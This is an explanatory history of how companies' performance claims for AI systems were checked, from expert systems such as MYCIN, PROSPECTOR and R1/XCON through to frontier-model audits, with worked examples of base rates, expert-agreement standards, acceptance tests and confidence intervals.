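# How companies' claims for AI systems were checked, from expert systems to frontier models

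## What a claim for an AI system says, and who can check it

Artificial intelligence (AI) commonly refers to computer programs that do work people associate with human intelligence, such as diagnosing a fault or reading an image. Since about 1980, companies have sold such programs with numerical claims about them, such as the share of orders handled correctly, the share of cancers found, or the amount of money saved. Checks confirmed some of these figures but found that others were too high and a few were too low. What a check can establish depends on how precisely the company worded its claim and who did the checking.

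### Expert systems and neural networks

An expert system is a program that applies hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists. Gevarter (1982), in *An Overview of Expert Systems*, a survey for the US space agency NASA, described its main parts. The rules sit in a knowledge base. A working memory holds the facts of the case in hand, and an inference engine looks for rules whose conditions match those facts and carries them out. R1, later XCON, was a program of this type with which Digital Equipment Corporation worked out the parts and layout of its computers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, printed one of its rules, which in plainer English runs roughly as follows:

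> If the current step is fitting circuit boards into a box and the program has already picked the next board to try, then go on to check whether the panel has room for a multiplexer (a device that lets several lines share one connection).

Carrying out a rule changes the working memory, so other rules match, and the program works through the job this way. A specialist can read any single rule and dispute it. Ideally, programmers can also correct the system by adding or deleting rules without changing the rest.

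A neural network is a model whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data. For monitoring, it is enough to think of it as a function:

ŷ = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ; w)

The x's are sensor readings, such as the fuel flow, air flow and temperature of a boiler. The output ŷ is an estimate, for example of the nitrogen oxides in the flue gas, and w stands for the weights. Inside f, each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a curve to the sum and passes the result to the next units. Engineers collect past readings and the true values measured at the same moments, and a training procedure adjusts w until ŷ is close to the measured values. To get an alarm instead of an estimate, they add a threshold t, and the alarm sounds whenever ŷ exceeds t. Lowering t catches more real cases but also causes more false alarms. A specialist has no list of rules to read, so checking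 the system mostly means comparing its outputs with right answers on data that the engineers did not use for fitting.

Expert systems reached the market first. Gevarter found that they had stayed in university laboratories through the 1970s and were just entering commerce. Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems*, traced much of their spread to MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. Its builders removed the medical knowledge, leaving an empty "shell" to which other people could add their own rules, and vendors were soon selling shells for personal computers. Public funding followed. Japan's Fifth Generation programme of 1981 helped prompt Britain's £350 million Alvey programme. By 1987 a typical British commercial system used fewer than 100 rules to diagnose faults in one piece of specialised equipment. Expectations were much higher. Bobrow and his co-authors thought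 it more useful to ask how well a program did on specific tasks than to argue over whether to call it "expert".

Neural networks are an older idea, but companies began selling them widely in the late 1980s, after a training method called backpropagation became well known in 1986. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the output, which makes it practical to train networks with several layers. Companies offered neural networks for jobs where examples were plentiful and rules were hard to write down, such as screening airline baggage for explosives or finding abnormal cells on a microscope slide. They later offered software that estimated a chimney's emissions from a plant's other instruments. Outputs like these are easier to score than much of what expert systems produced. *Expert system verification and validation* (O'Keefe and O'Leary, 1993) gives the example of a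 page of tax advice, which takes considerable expertise to compare with another plan, and even then the difference is hard to measure.

### The five parts of a claim

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a given task at a given level of performance. A safety claim is a statement that a system, or the organisation running it, keeps a given harm below a given level. Either can be split into five parts: the task, the population of cases, the measure, the comparator (the alternative the system is measured against) and the conditions of use. In an invented example, a sales brochure for a product that predicts which companies will go bankrupt says, "Our system is 95% accurate". O'Keefe and O'Leary also used bankruptcy prediction as an example.

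The brochure does not fully define the task, because it does not specify whether the system predicts bankruptcy within twelve months, five years or some other period. Two checkers who assumed different periods could score the same output without making a mistake and get different totals.

The claim also leaves out which kinds of cases the system was tested on. O'Keefe and O'Leary warned that a figure like "95% perfect" may be meaningless because it depends on the test cases. Many of the cases an expert handles are routine, and the expert's value lies in the difficult ones. If a seller gets 95% on plainly healthy and plainly failing firms, and a bank gets 70% with the same product on doubtful borrowers, both results may be correct.

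Accuracy is a weak measure. It usually means the share of all cases that the system got right, but a brochure writer could also mean that the system caught 95% of the bankruptcies, or that 95% of its warnings were correct. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A plain count of errors also treats every mistake as equally costly, while a lender would consider some mistakes more costly than others.

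The most serious omission in this example is the comparator. By O'Keefe and O'Leary's figures, roughly 95 to 98% of US firms do not go bankrupt in a given year, so predicting survival for every firm would be right that often without identifying a single bankruptcy. Other comparators are possible, each suited to a different question. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026) distinguishes comparisons of a model against a clinician, one model against another, and readings made with the software's help against readings made without it.

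Conditions of use cover everything about the trial that a buyer would have to reproduce, such as who enters the data, what threshold the operator sets, and whether an analyst may overrule the output. If the seller's staff tidied the accounts by hand before the test, the test did not measure how the system performs for a bank that feeds in raw accounts. *TRIAGE* (2026) lists the choice of threshold and the origin of the data among the details that papers on diagnostic AI frequently leave out. The system's version matters too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that current AI systems change so often that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

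With all five parts, the brochure might read: "When a bank's own clerks enter the latest published accounts of manufacturers with more than 50 employees, version 2 flags 80% of the firms that go bankrupt within twelve months and 5% of those that do not. The bank's analysts, working from the same accounts, flag 60% and 5%." Anyone with the software, the accounts, the analysts' verdicts and a list of bankruptcies can check this claim.

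### Right answers, errors and base rates

The list of bankruptcies is the reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct when someone scores a system's output. A reference standard can come from later events, as this one does, from laboratory measurements, or from the opinions of specialists. A score is only as reliable as its reference standard, and specialists can be wrong or disagree with each other.

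Once there is a reference standard, every case falls into one of four cells. For the invented system, with 10,000 firms of which 300 go bankrupt, the counts are these:

| | Went bankrupt | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real cases that a system flags, here 240 of 300, or 80%. (Medical papers call it sensitivity.) The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 485 of 9,700, or 5%. The base rate is how common the real cases are among everything examined, here 3%. Writing d, f and b for the three, overall accuracy is

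accuracy = b × d + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

which comes to just under 95%. So the brochure's figure was fair, and it still told a buyer almost nothing. The clerk with the stamp scores 97% on the same firms. The bank's analysts, who miss twice as many bankruptcies as the system, score about 94%, less than one point below it.

How far a user can trust a warning also depends on the base rate. Of the 725 flagged firms, 240 went bankrupt, so one warning in three was right. If half the firms in the sample had been heading for bankruptcy, about 94% of warnings would have been right at the same detection and false alarm rates. A seller who tests a system on equal numbers of good and bad cases can therefore accurately report a figure that no user will see in practice. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a 2025 review, calls for the full table of counts in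 place of any single score. Many of the tests it covers came with too few figures to reconstruct that table.

### Verification and validation

O'Keefe and O'Leary use "verify" to mean checking that a system's builders made it to specification, and "validate" to mean checking that it does the job its users need. Software can do much of the verifying for rule-based programs by searching for rules with the same conditions but contradictory conclusions, chains of reasoning that circle back to their start, and conditions that nothing in the program can ever satisfy. The computing time grows quickly with the number of rules. One such tool, KB-Reducer, needed 40 seconds for 30 rules and 10 hours for 370.

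A set of rules can pass all these searches and still give bad advice, because the specialist's rules were mistaken or because nobody thought to write a rule that was needed. Only validation will find these errors, and in the 1980s it was the weaker of the two practices. Gevarter wrote in 1982 that the field still had to develop a method for it. Four years later, *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986) described most validation efforts as ad hoc and informal, and said some were of dubious value.

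Validation can reject a system that is good enough or accept one that is not. O'Keefe and O'Leary called the chance of the first error builder's risk and the chance of the second user's risk. Stricter tests reduce the user's risk but raise the builder's unless the tester also gathers more cases. The right balance depends on how serious an error would be. O'Keefe and O'Leary thought that in medicine the user's risk had to be virtually zero, which is very hard to demonstrate.

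In recent writing on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best, "verification" has a broader meaning. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean confirming that any specific claim is true, including claims about a company's conduct, such as how much computing power it used to train a model.

### Who checks, and what they examine

Standards bodies classify checkers by their interest in what they check. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines three types. A first-party checker is whoever provides the object, which for an AI system means the company that makes or sells it (*first-party conformity assessment activity*, 2013). A second-party checker has a user's interest in the object, as a purchaser does (*second-party conformity assessment activity*, 2013). A third-party checker is independent of the provider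 and has no user's interest (*third-party conformity assessment activity*, 2013). *Learn the Basics*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, puts government in a separate, fourth role because of its regulatory powers.

The maker, the customer and outside experts each have a weakness as checkers. The maker knows the system best but has the most to gain from a good result; O'Keefe and O'Leary compared a developer who runs the only tests to a fox guarding a henhouse. A customer can try the system on its own cases in an acceptance test, a trial run before adoption, but may lack the expertise to judge the answers. Outside experts have their own biases. Some expect too much or too little of an answer once they know a computer produced it, so careful testers hide where each answer came from. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI companies' statements draw on inside knowledge but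 lack credibility, while independent assessors often lack the access they would need to judge the risk.

Access matters more when a claim is about an organisation than when it is about a system. A checker tests a system by giving it cases and scoring the outputs. An audit checks a claim or practice against a stated criterion and ends in a reported finding. An audit of a company can draw on staff interviews, training records and board minutes. Suppose an AI laboratory claims that its model will not help anyone write malicious software and that thieves cannot steal the model. An outsider can test much of the first claim by sending requests to the model. Requests cannot settle the second claim, which depends on who holds passwords and how the company guards its computers. They also cannot show whether staff inside the company use a version with the safeguards switched off. Brundage and colleagues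 call it an "abstraction error" to examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation.

### Four ways a claim can end

A claim is confirmed when a check that fits its five parts gives the stated result, within the margin that the number of cases allows. It is corrected when the check gives a higher or lower figure but the system still does the task at a useful level. If a bank tried the invented bankruptcy system and it caught 70% or 88% of failures, the claim of 80% would need correcting. A claim is refuted when the system does not do the task at a useful level, or when its stated advantage over the comparator disappears. For example, the bank's analysts might catch just as many failures once they had the same accounts.

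In the remaining outcome, the company stops making the claim or the product leaves the market, and nobody publishes a finding. This is weak evidence against the claim. A product may disappear because it never worked, because a rival undercut it, or because the computers it ran on went out of production, and outsiders can seldom tell which without a published check.

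## Agreement with experts as the measure of success

Early builders of expert systems often scored their programs against specialists because they had no better reference standard. One example was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. A doctor who suspects a dangerous infection has to choose drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN's developers considered two other standards in *The Problem of Evaluation*, a 1984 book chapter. One was the organism that the laboratory eventually found, but a program might sensibly recommend drugs against the four most likely bacteria when the cause was a rare fifth that no specialist would have expected. The other was the patient's recovery, but patients can die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one. So the developers counted MYCIN's advice as correct if it agreed with the experts,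 even if the experts later turned out to be wrong.

### MYCIN's advice on meningitis

The MYCIN team first tried this standard on patients with bacteria in the blood. Five Stanford specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 cases. In a second study, five specialists from Stanford and five from elsewhere judged 15 cases. Both times the approval rate was about 75%. The developers had wanted at least 90% before they offered MYCIN for clinical use, but they could not tell whether 75% was poor, because nobody had scored doctors the same way.

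The judges in both studies also knew that a computer had produced the advice, and some seem to have held it to a stricter standard than they would a colleague's. One objected that the computer could not properly sense how sick the patient was, which is an opinion about computers in medicine and would have applied equally to good and bad advice.

The third study removed this problem by blinding the judges, which means hiding the source of each answer from them. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the choice of drugs for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Eight people at Stanford read a written summary of each case and prescribed treatment: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident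 (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. Including the treatment the hospital had given, there were ten prescriptions per case.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which the researchers had shuffled and put in a uniform format. The judges did not know that a computer had written any of them. Each judge first wrote down their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" covers the first two ratings.

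| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases with approval from at least five of eight judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
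| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN won majority approval in 70% of cases, close to the 75% in the earlier studies, although the infections were different. The new study also scored doctors, and none of the Stanford specialists did as well as MYCIN, whose approval rate had looked disappointing on its own.

The result supports the claim that MYCIN chose drugs for such cases about as well as specialists did, but it is weak evidence that MYCIN was better. The ten prescribers differed by more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.01), but that test covers the whole group, including the student. MYCIN led the best-rated faculty member by two ratings out of 80. On majority approval it only tied with the hospital's own doctors, even though they had given two or three drugs in eight cases, six of which needed at most one.

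The three cases in which MYCIN failed to win a majority of the judges show how much a score could depend on prescribing style. MYCIN recommended penicillin in all three. In one of them, four judges had also chosen penicillin, but the other four rejected MYCIN's advice because they wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory identified the organism. Yet the drugs MYCIN recommended would have worked against the organism eventually found in each of the ten patients.

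The study has other limits, and Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the main one. They chose varied, difficult cases, so the 65% does not estimate performance on typical patients in practice. The Stanford doctors also had to prescribe from a written summary, without seeing the patient. The judges were outsiders, but MYCIN's developers designed and reported the test.

### How far the judges disagreed

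In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, reanalysed the ratings, and *The Problem of Evaluation* gives his results. Pairs of judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Since the judges accepted a little over half of all prescriptions, two people approving prescriptions at random at that rate would have agreed about 50% of the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, no more than five of the eight judges gave the same verdict.

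Some judges disagreed with themselves. Letsinger found 15 ratings in which a judge rejected a treatment identical to their own, and 22 in which a judge rated identical treatments for the same patient differently. This may be partly because the forms also showed doses, which the judges were told to ignore. He also looked for a pattern that would explain the disagreement between judges, such as a few confusing cases, a few unusually strict judges or rival schools of thought, but found little evidence of one.

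He also used the judges to score one another by matching each judge's own treatment to an identical one on the list, which was possible for 71 of the 80 treatments. The judges' treatments received about 70% approval on average, and half of the judges scored higher than MYCIN. The comparison is rough, but it qualifies the published finding that MYCIN outscored every human among the ten prescribers in the study, because some of the specialists who judged them would probably have scored higher than MYCIN.

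MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as running in a research setting and needing further evaluation before hospitals could rely on it. Three years later, Yu and colleagues still listed its acceptability to doctors, effect on patients, cost and legal implications as open questions. Answering them would have required trials with the intended users, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that essentially no expert system had been formally assessed in that way. MYCIN's commercial influence came instead through its shell and, Wyatt adds, its developers' publications.

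### PROSPECTOR's uranium scores

SRI International, a research institute in California, built PROSPECTOR to help geologists judge whether a site was worth drilling. As Hart, Duda and Einaudi (1978) explained in *PROSPECTOR*, the program represented each type of ore deposit as a model, which was a network of inference rules. A geologist filled in a questionnaire about the rocks of a region, and the program combined the answers into a score from −5 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable).

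In *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation*, Gaschnig (1980) reported a test of Prospector's model for one class of uranium deposit in sandstone. He wrote that no objective measures of human geologists' performance existed, so he compared the program with one expert, Ruffin Rackley, who scored eight regions on the same scale and from the same data.

| Region | PROSPECTOR | Rackley | Gap |
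|---|---|---|---|
| Oil Mountain | 3.32 | 1.70 | 1.62 |
| Black Hills | 4.33 | 3.50 | 0.83 |
| Shirley Basin | 4.13 | 4.95 | 0.82 |
| Fox Hills | 2.17 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| Ambrosia Lake | 4.39 | 5.00 | 0.61 |
| Gas Hills | 4.37 | 4.90 | 0.53 |
| Crooks Gap | 4.26 | 4.70 | 0.44 |
| Powder River | 4.40 | 4.40 | 0.00 |

The average gap is 0.69, or 6.9% of the ten-point scale. Gaschnig also compared 14 parts of the model in each region, such as its assessment of whether the sediments were suitable. The average gap over those 112 comparisons was 7.0%. The program therefore reached Rackley's conclusions largely through the same intermediate judgments.

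This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Rackley had designed the model and the builders had fine-tuned it on the same eight regions. Tuning a rule-based system means changing its rules, or the weight each one carries, until its conclusions match the expert's. Close agreement on the regions used for tuning is therefore to be expected, and is little evidence of how the model will do elsewhere. Gaschnig had written a year earlier, in *Preliminary Performance Analysis of the PROSPECTOR Consultant System for Mineral Exploration* (1979), that such results measure how well a model captures its designer's intentions, and he recommended using them to find the parts that need revising. The 6.9% measures how closely the model matched Rackley's judgment, and gives no information about how much uranium was in the ground.

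Even as a measure of fidelity to Rackley's judgment, the average difference makes PROSPECTOR look better than it was. Rackley gave six of the eight regions 3.5 or more, so someone who gave every region 4.4 would have missed his scores by an average of 1.06, or 10.6% of the scale, though picking 4.4 requires knowing his scores. PROSPECTOR's worst miss was Oil Mountain, one of the two regions that Rackley rated low. A geologist relying on the program would have thought it much more promising than Rackley did.

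Gaschnig then applied the model to five regions chosen by the US Department of Energy. Several geologists filled in the questionnaire independently, which showed how much the result depended on who supplied the data. For the Moorcroft region, the scores ranged only from 3.88 to 4.00. For Northwest Gillette, one geologist's answers gave 0.10 and another's gave 3.64. The program could trace that gap to particular sections of the model, including the one on sediments, so the geologists knew which observations to discuss. This is useful, but Gaschnig was again comparing scores with other scores, not with drilling results.

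Prospector II, the US Geological Survey's successor to Prospector, sorted mineral deposits into types. In *Numerical Mineral Deposit Models*, McCammon compared it with a panel of eight geologists on 124 deposits in Alaska. Both worked from the same written descriptions, and the program's first choice matched the panel's for 103 deposits (83%). This is better evidence than agreement with the model's own designer, but the test only covered classifying deposits that people had already found.

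### The molybdenum at Mount Tolman

The best-known claim for PROSPECTOR is that it found molybdenum, a metal used mainly in steel. The claim goes back to *Recognition of a Hidden Mineral Deposit by an Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 1982 article in *Science* by Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart. It reported that the program had identified buried ore at Mount Tolman in Washington State, which drilling then confirmed. SRI's web page for the 1978 paper by Hart and colleagues now describes the prediction of a "hitherto unknown" deposit. The online glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* calls the program "instrumental in discovering" a deposit worth 100 million dollars in 1984.

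The deposit had been known since 1912, according to the US Geological Survey record reproduced in Western Mining History's *Mount Tolman*. Early miners there looked for silver, but large companies were exploring the mountain for molybdenum well before the *Science* article. Bear Creek Mining leased the property in 1964 and had drilled 45,000 feet by 1976. AMAX took over in 1978 and drilled another 386,827 feet in about two years, at a cost of about $10 million.

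The drilling outlined a huge, low-grade deposit. Lasmanis and Utterback (1995), in *The Mount Tolman porphyry molybdenum-copper deposit, Ferry County, Washington*, put it at 2.18 billion tonnes of ore averaging 0.093% molybdenum disulphide, the mineral containing the metal. An open pit could have reached 816 million tonnes of the ore. The survey record ranks Mount Tolman third or fourth among the world's molybdenum deposits.

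No company had mined that molybdenum by early 2006. The only recorded production was lead, copper and silver from small workings, including some in the 1930s. AMAX ended its lease in 1982. According to the survey record, it could not agree on a start date with the Colville Confederated Tribes, who own the land. ICT News reported in early 2006 that the company left because molybdenum prices had fallen. Both may be true, since low prices give a company a reason to delay. By 2006 the tribes had a moratorium on mining and were about to vote on whether to lift it.

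The textbook's date cannot be right, because AMAX had left two years before 1984 and, by McCammon's account, work on PROSPECTOR had stopped in 1983. The glossary gives no source for the 100 million dollars, and the figure matches neither the size of the deposit nor the income from it. At five dollars a pound, the upper end of the usual price according to ICT News, the molybdenum in AMAX's mining plan would have sold for roughly four billion dollars before costs, but as of 2006 it had produced no income.

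A narrower claim may still be correct, namely that PROSPECTOR marked out part of a known deposit where drilling later found ore. The published drilling totals cover the whole mountain, so they do not show how much of the ore lay in the ground the program picked. They also do not show whether the program changed anyone's plans. AMAX based its measured reserves on a regular grid of holes 61 metres apart, and drilling to that pattern would probably have tested much of the same ground anyway.

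### The case for and against expert agreement

The argument for using specialists as the reference standard can be set out in four steps:

1. When a system gives advice, nobody knows the right answer, and later events may never supply it.
2. Specialists who see the same facts come closer to the right answer than anyone else.
3. So a system that agrees with specialists as often as they agree with one another is as good as they are.
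4. A system that good is worth using.

Later events can supply more of the answer than this suggests. For MYCIN, the laboratory's eventual finding was a partial standard, which Yu and colleagues reported alongside the judges' opinions. Used alone, it would have rewarded doctors for prescribing every drug that might help. Relying on opinion was harder to justify for PROSPECTOR, because drilling measures what is in the ground. In *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, Hollister (1983) reported that PROSPECTOR's copper programs, given surface data from Island Copper in British Columbia and other deposits, identified the part with the richest ore each time. Hollister was also a co-author of the *Science* article, so the check was not independent, but he did compare the programs' results with the ore itself. This standard is expensive to apply, as the bill at Mount Tolman shows.

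Specialists are probably the best available judges of a difficult prescription. The MYCIN study supports this to some extent, since doctors with more training generally scored higher. But specialists can share a mistake, and a system that avoids it then scores lower than one that repeats it. Expert agreement therefore cannot show that a system is better than the experts. Expert opinion also changes. *Low-fluorine Stockwork Molybdenite Deposits* (Ludington, Hammarstrom and Piatak, 2009) moved Mount Tolman out of that class and into the copper deposits, so a program that had matched the older classification would now count as wrong.

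The inference from equal agreement to equal skill is the weakest. When judges often disagree, everyone's score moves towards the middle, and a mediocre system becomes hard to tell from a good one. If the judges had voted at random, MYCIN, the faculty and the student would all have scored about the same. The student's 30% and the resident's 45% are therefore important evidence that the judges could still tell weaker prescribing from stronger. Gaschnig's test had no such check. The ten cases in the MYCIN study are also too few to reveal a rare but dangerous error, and a system could match the specialists' average while making mistakes that none of them would make.

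Whether a system is worth using depends on things that a panel doesn't see in case summaries, such as how long the system takes, whether its users enter the facts correctly and whether they act on its advice. Digital Equipment Corporation also began by having six experts check XCON's work, but it could observe these other things in its factory.

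## Acceptance tests and performance in use

Digital Equipment Corporation wanted R1, the program it later called XCON, for a job with fairly clear right and wrong answers. Customers ordered VAX-11/780 computers from about 420 components, and most orders were one of a kind. Before a technician could assemble the machine, someone had to notice any missing parts and work out where each board, cabinet and cable went. Digital could judge R1 first in an acceptance test and later by its field performance, meaning how it handled ordinary orders that nobody had selected for a test.

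### A commitment to get 75% of orders right

*The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 account of the project, describes how the target was set. In April 1979 McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, showed Digital a prototype with about 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly but made mistakes on complex ones. From the number and kinds of mistakes, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, and he suggested that an adequate version would take four or five months. After some discussion, the suggestion "somehow became a commitment". He was to deliver, by the end of September, a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and that programmers could easily correct when it got one wrong.

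McDermott delivered R1 a day and a half early, although he had underestimated the work. By then it had about 750 rules, three times as many as the prototype. In his April technical report, *R1*, McDermott (1980) attributed the growth to knowledge the experts had left out. They had assured him that he had all the relevant knowledge, but they recalled many exceptions only when they saw a configuration that violated one.

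The commitment did not define when an order counted as correct. A typical order had about 90 components, and R1 took roughly 1,000 steps to configure it. If 89 components were in the right place and one cable was the wrong length, factory staff who could swap the cable in a minute might call the order correct, but an engineer checking the diagrams would not.

Digital ran its acceptance test in October and November 1979. It gave R1 the 50 most recently booked orders, in batches of ten, and six experts examined the output. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. After each batch they sent faulty rules to McDermott and faulty component descriptions to an engineer at Digital. The two men fixed the faults, and R1 redid the failed orders along with the next ten.

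The experts found 12 mistakes, ten of which concerned details finer than Digital's human configurers normally worked out. They were extremely impressed and thought R1 would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses, but nobody scored human configurers on the same orders. Digital decided to start using R1 in at least one of its assembly plants.

This was a better test than most expert systems of the time received. Digital used its latest real orders, so nobody could pick cases that suited the program. The experts also had a firmer basis for their judgments than the doctors who rated MYCIN's prescriptions, because the parts of a computer either fit together or do not. The weak points were the small sample and the way people interpreted the result.

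### What 50 orders could establish

McDermott counted mistakes, whereas the commitment was about orders. If each of the 12 mistakes fell in a different order, R1 got 38 of 50 right, or 76%. That is just above the target, but another 50 orders would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, produces a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. For a share p observed in n cases, one standard version, the Wilson interval, is

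[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For p = 0.76 and n = 50 it runs from 63% to 86%. The result depends heavily on what counts as a faulty order:

| Mistakes counted | Orders right (of 50) | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12, each in a different order | 38 | 76% | 63% to 86% |
| All 12, but concentrated in eight orders | 42 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
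| Only the two at the level of detail people worked at, in different orders | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |

On the strict count in the top row, the test did not establish that R1 met its 75% target, because a true rate of 65% could easily have produced the same result. R1 would have needed 44 correct orders out of 50 for the lower end of the interval to exceed 75%.

The same count does rule out a success rate of 90%. A program with that rate would produce 12 or more faulty orders in only about one in 300 tests of 50 orders. This conclusion holds if the mistakes fell in at least ten different orders. If they fell in nine or fewer, 90% stays just inside the interval. The mistakes could also have affected more than 12 orders, because the 12 items counted in McDermott's 1980 report are "pieces of errorful knowledge", and one bad rule can spoil several orders.

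The interval assumes a single program with a constant success rate, but the experts tested a program that was repaired between batches, up to four times before the last one. The 76% is therefore an average over several versions, and the final version was presumably better than the first. The final version could have had a success rate of 90%, but the test gave little evidence for it.

After the repairs, R1 configured all 50 orders correctly, as McDermott's shorter conference paper on R1 (1980) also reported. This result shows that the repairs worked on the orders that had prompted them, but only fresh orders could have shown how good the repaired program was. PROSPECTOR's close agreement with its designer on the regions used for tuning has the same weakness.

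Testing R1 on new orders mattered because much of its knowledge dealt with exceptions, and a test could not reveal a mistake in a rule that never applied. In his technical report, McDermott traced 20 sample orders through the program. Excluding the rules that only printed the results, about a third of the rules applied to every order and about a third applied to none. He suspected that 200 orders would leave very few rules unused.

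A small test can miss most of a program's faults. Suppose a program has 20 separate faults, each of which spoils one order in 100, and testers try it on 50 orders. Each fault has a 60% chance of staying hidden, so on average the testers would find eight and miss 12. After they fixed those eight, the rest would still spoil about 11% of new orders.

### The problem reports of 1980

Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980. The employee who had configured VAX-11/780 orders became R1's supervisor and checked each of its diagrams before passing it to the technicians. Later that year Digital introduced a standard form, which supervisors filled in whenever they believed R1 had configured a system incorrectly. From May to December they sent in reports on about 40% of orders.

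Many people at Digital were disturbed by this. After the acceptance test, they had expected R1 to be getting at least 90% of orders right before long. But a report was not always R1's fault. McDermott wrote that the problems fell fairly evenly into five classes:

- a wrong component description in the database;
- a wrong rule;
- a missing rule;
- an error in the order as someone had entered it;
- a misunderstanding by the person reporting, with nothing actually wrong.

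If the classes were exactly equal, each accounted for 8% of orders. The failure rate then depends on which classes count:

| What counts as a failure | Orders affected | Remaining orders |
|---|---|---|
| Any report | 40% | 60% |
| Any real problem, including wrong input | 32% | 68% |
| A fault in R1's rules or component data | 24% | 76% |
| A fault in R1's rules only | 16% | 84% |

The row that counts faults in R1's rules or component data is the fairest comparison with the acceptance test, in which the experts also counted both kinds. In that row, about 24% of orders had faults caused by R1. This estimate assumes that each reported order had a single cause and that supervisors caught every fault; any they missed would raise it. The phrase "fairly evenly" is also imprecise. If the three classes made up between 50% and 70% of the reports, the share of faulty orders would be between 20% and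 28%.

So R1 got about 76% of orders right in use, the same share as in the test. The exact match is partly luck, because the program and its use had changed in ways that could have raised or lowered the success rate. McDermott and three colleagues had rewritten R1 in a newer version of its programming language, which cut it to about 500 rules. By June the average order contained many more components. In October Digital extended R1 to another model, the VAX-11/750, and during the year its use spread to all the company's US assembly plants.

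Still, none of the four ways of counting gives 90%, and a strict reading of the acceptance test would have prepared Digital for something close to what happened. People were most likely disappointed because they had discounted the ten fine-detail mistakes. Without those mistakes, R1 had got 96% of the test orders right, so 90% in use would have looked like a cautious forecast. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still "a very inexperienced configurer". Both may have contributed, since inexperience would explain why faults remained and discounting the mistakes would explain why people expected so few.

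R1 also disappointed its users in a way that counting errors in the acceptance test would not have revealed. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, as its designers had intended. In July 1980 a plant manager complained about these additions. His plant built what it could from the parts listed in an incomplete order and asked the customer about the others, so it could not use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. In O'Keefe and O'Leary's terms, R1 passed verification on this point but failed validation. McDermott and two Digital employees changed the program to configure such orders a second time without the components that depended on missing parts. The change took less than a month of one person's work.

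The acceptance decision was reasonable even if R1 was right only three times in four. A supervisor checked each configuration, every report went to someone who could fix the fault, and the fixes applied to all later orders. The reports served as a continuous test on a far larger sample than the original 50. By December, Digital's staff and the Carnegie Mellon group had added about 100 rules in response. A buyer who planned to use the diagrams without checking them would have needed a much better program.

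### Where the 95 to 98% figure comes from

Accounts of R1 usually give it a much higher score than 76%. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, state that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and "achieved 95-98% accuracy", which implies 1,600 to 4,000 faulty orders. The notes do not specify who measured the accuracy, on which orders, or whether a mistake in one cable counted.

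The earliest documented result in that range is in McDermott's report of April 1980. He wrote that experts had examined R1's output for more than 300 orders since the acceptance test, and that all but nine configurations were "acceptable", which is about 97% (95% interval roughly 94% to 98%). This figure resembles the later one and the two may be related, but no evidence connects them, and a result from early 1980 could not describe the accuracy of a much larger program in 1986.

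The 97% is also hard to reconcile with the problem reports that began in May. Chance cannot explain a drop from 97% to 76% in samples of this size, so either the orders and the program changed a great deal within weeks or the checkers used different standards. R1's acceptance test results give some support to a difference in standards. R1 scored 96% on that test if only the two larger mistakes count, which is very close to the 97%, and 76% if all 12 count, which matches the figure from the factories. "Acceptable" may have meant that a technician could build the machine from the diagram, even if some details were wrong. But the rewritten program and the more complex orders came at about the same time, and McDermott's totals do not separate their effects from a change in standards.

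Later accounts describe R1's growth more clearly than its accuracy. Polit, a Digital employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond*, which was based on a 1983 talk, that the version delivered in 1980 could configure many of the orders it received, but Digital had to extend and refine it before it became dependable. By the time he wrote, R1 had 2,500 rules and handled every VAX-11 computer the company made in the United States. He called it far superior to the original but gave no error rate.

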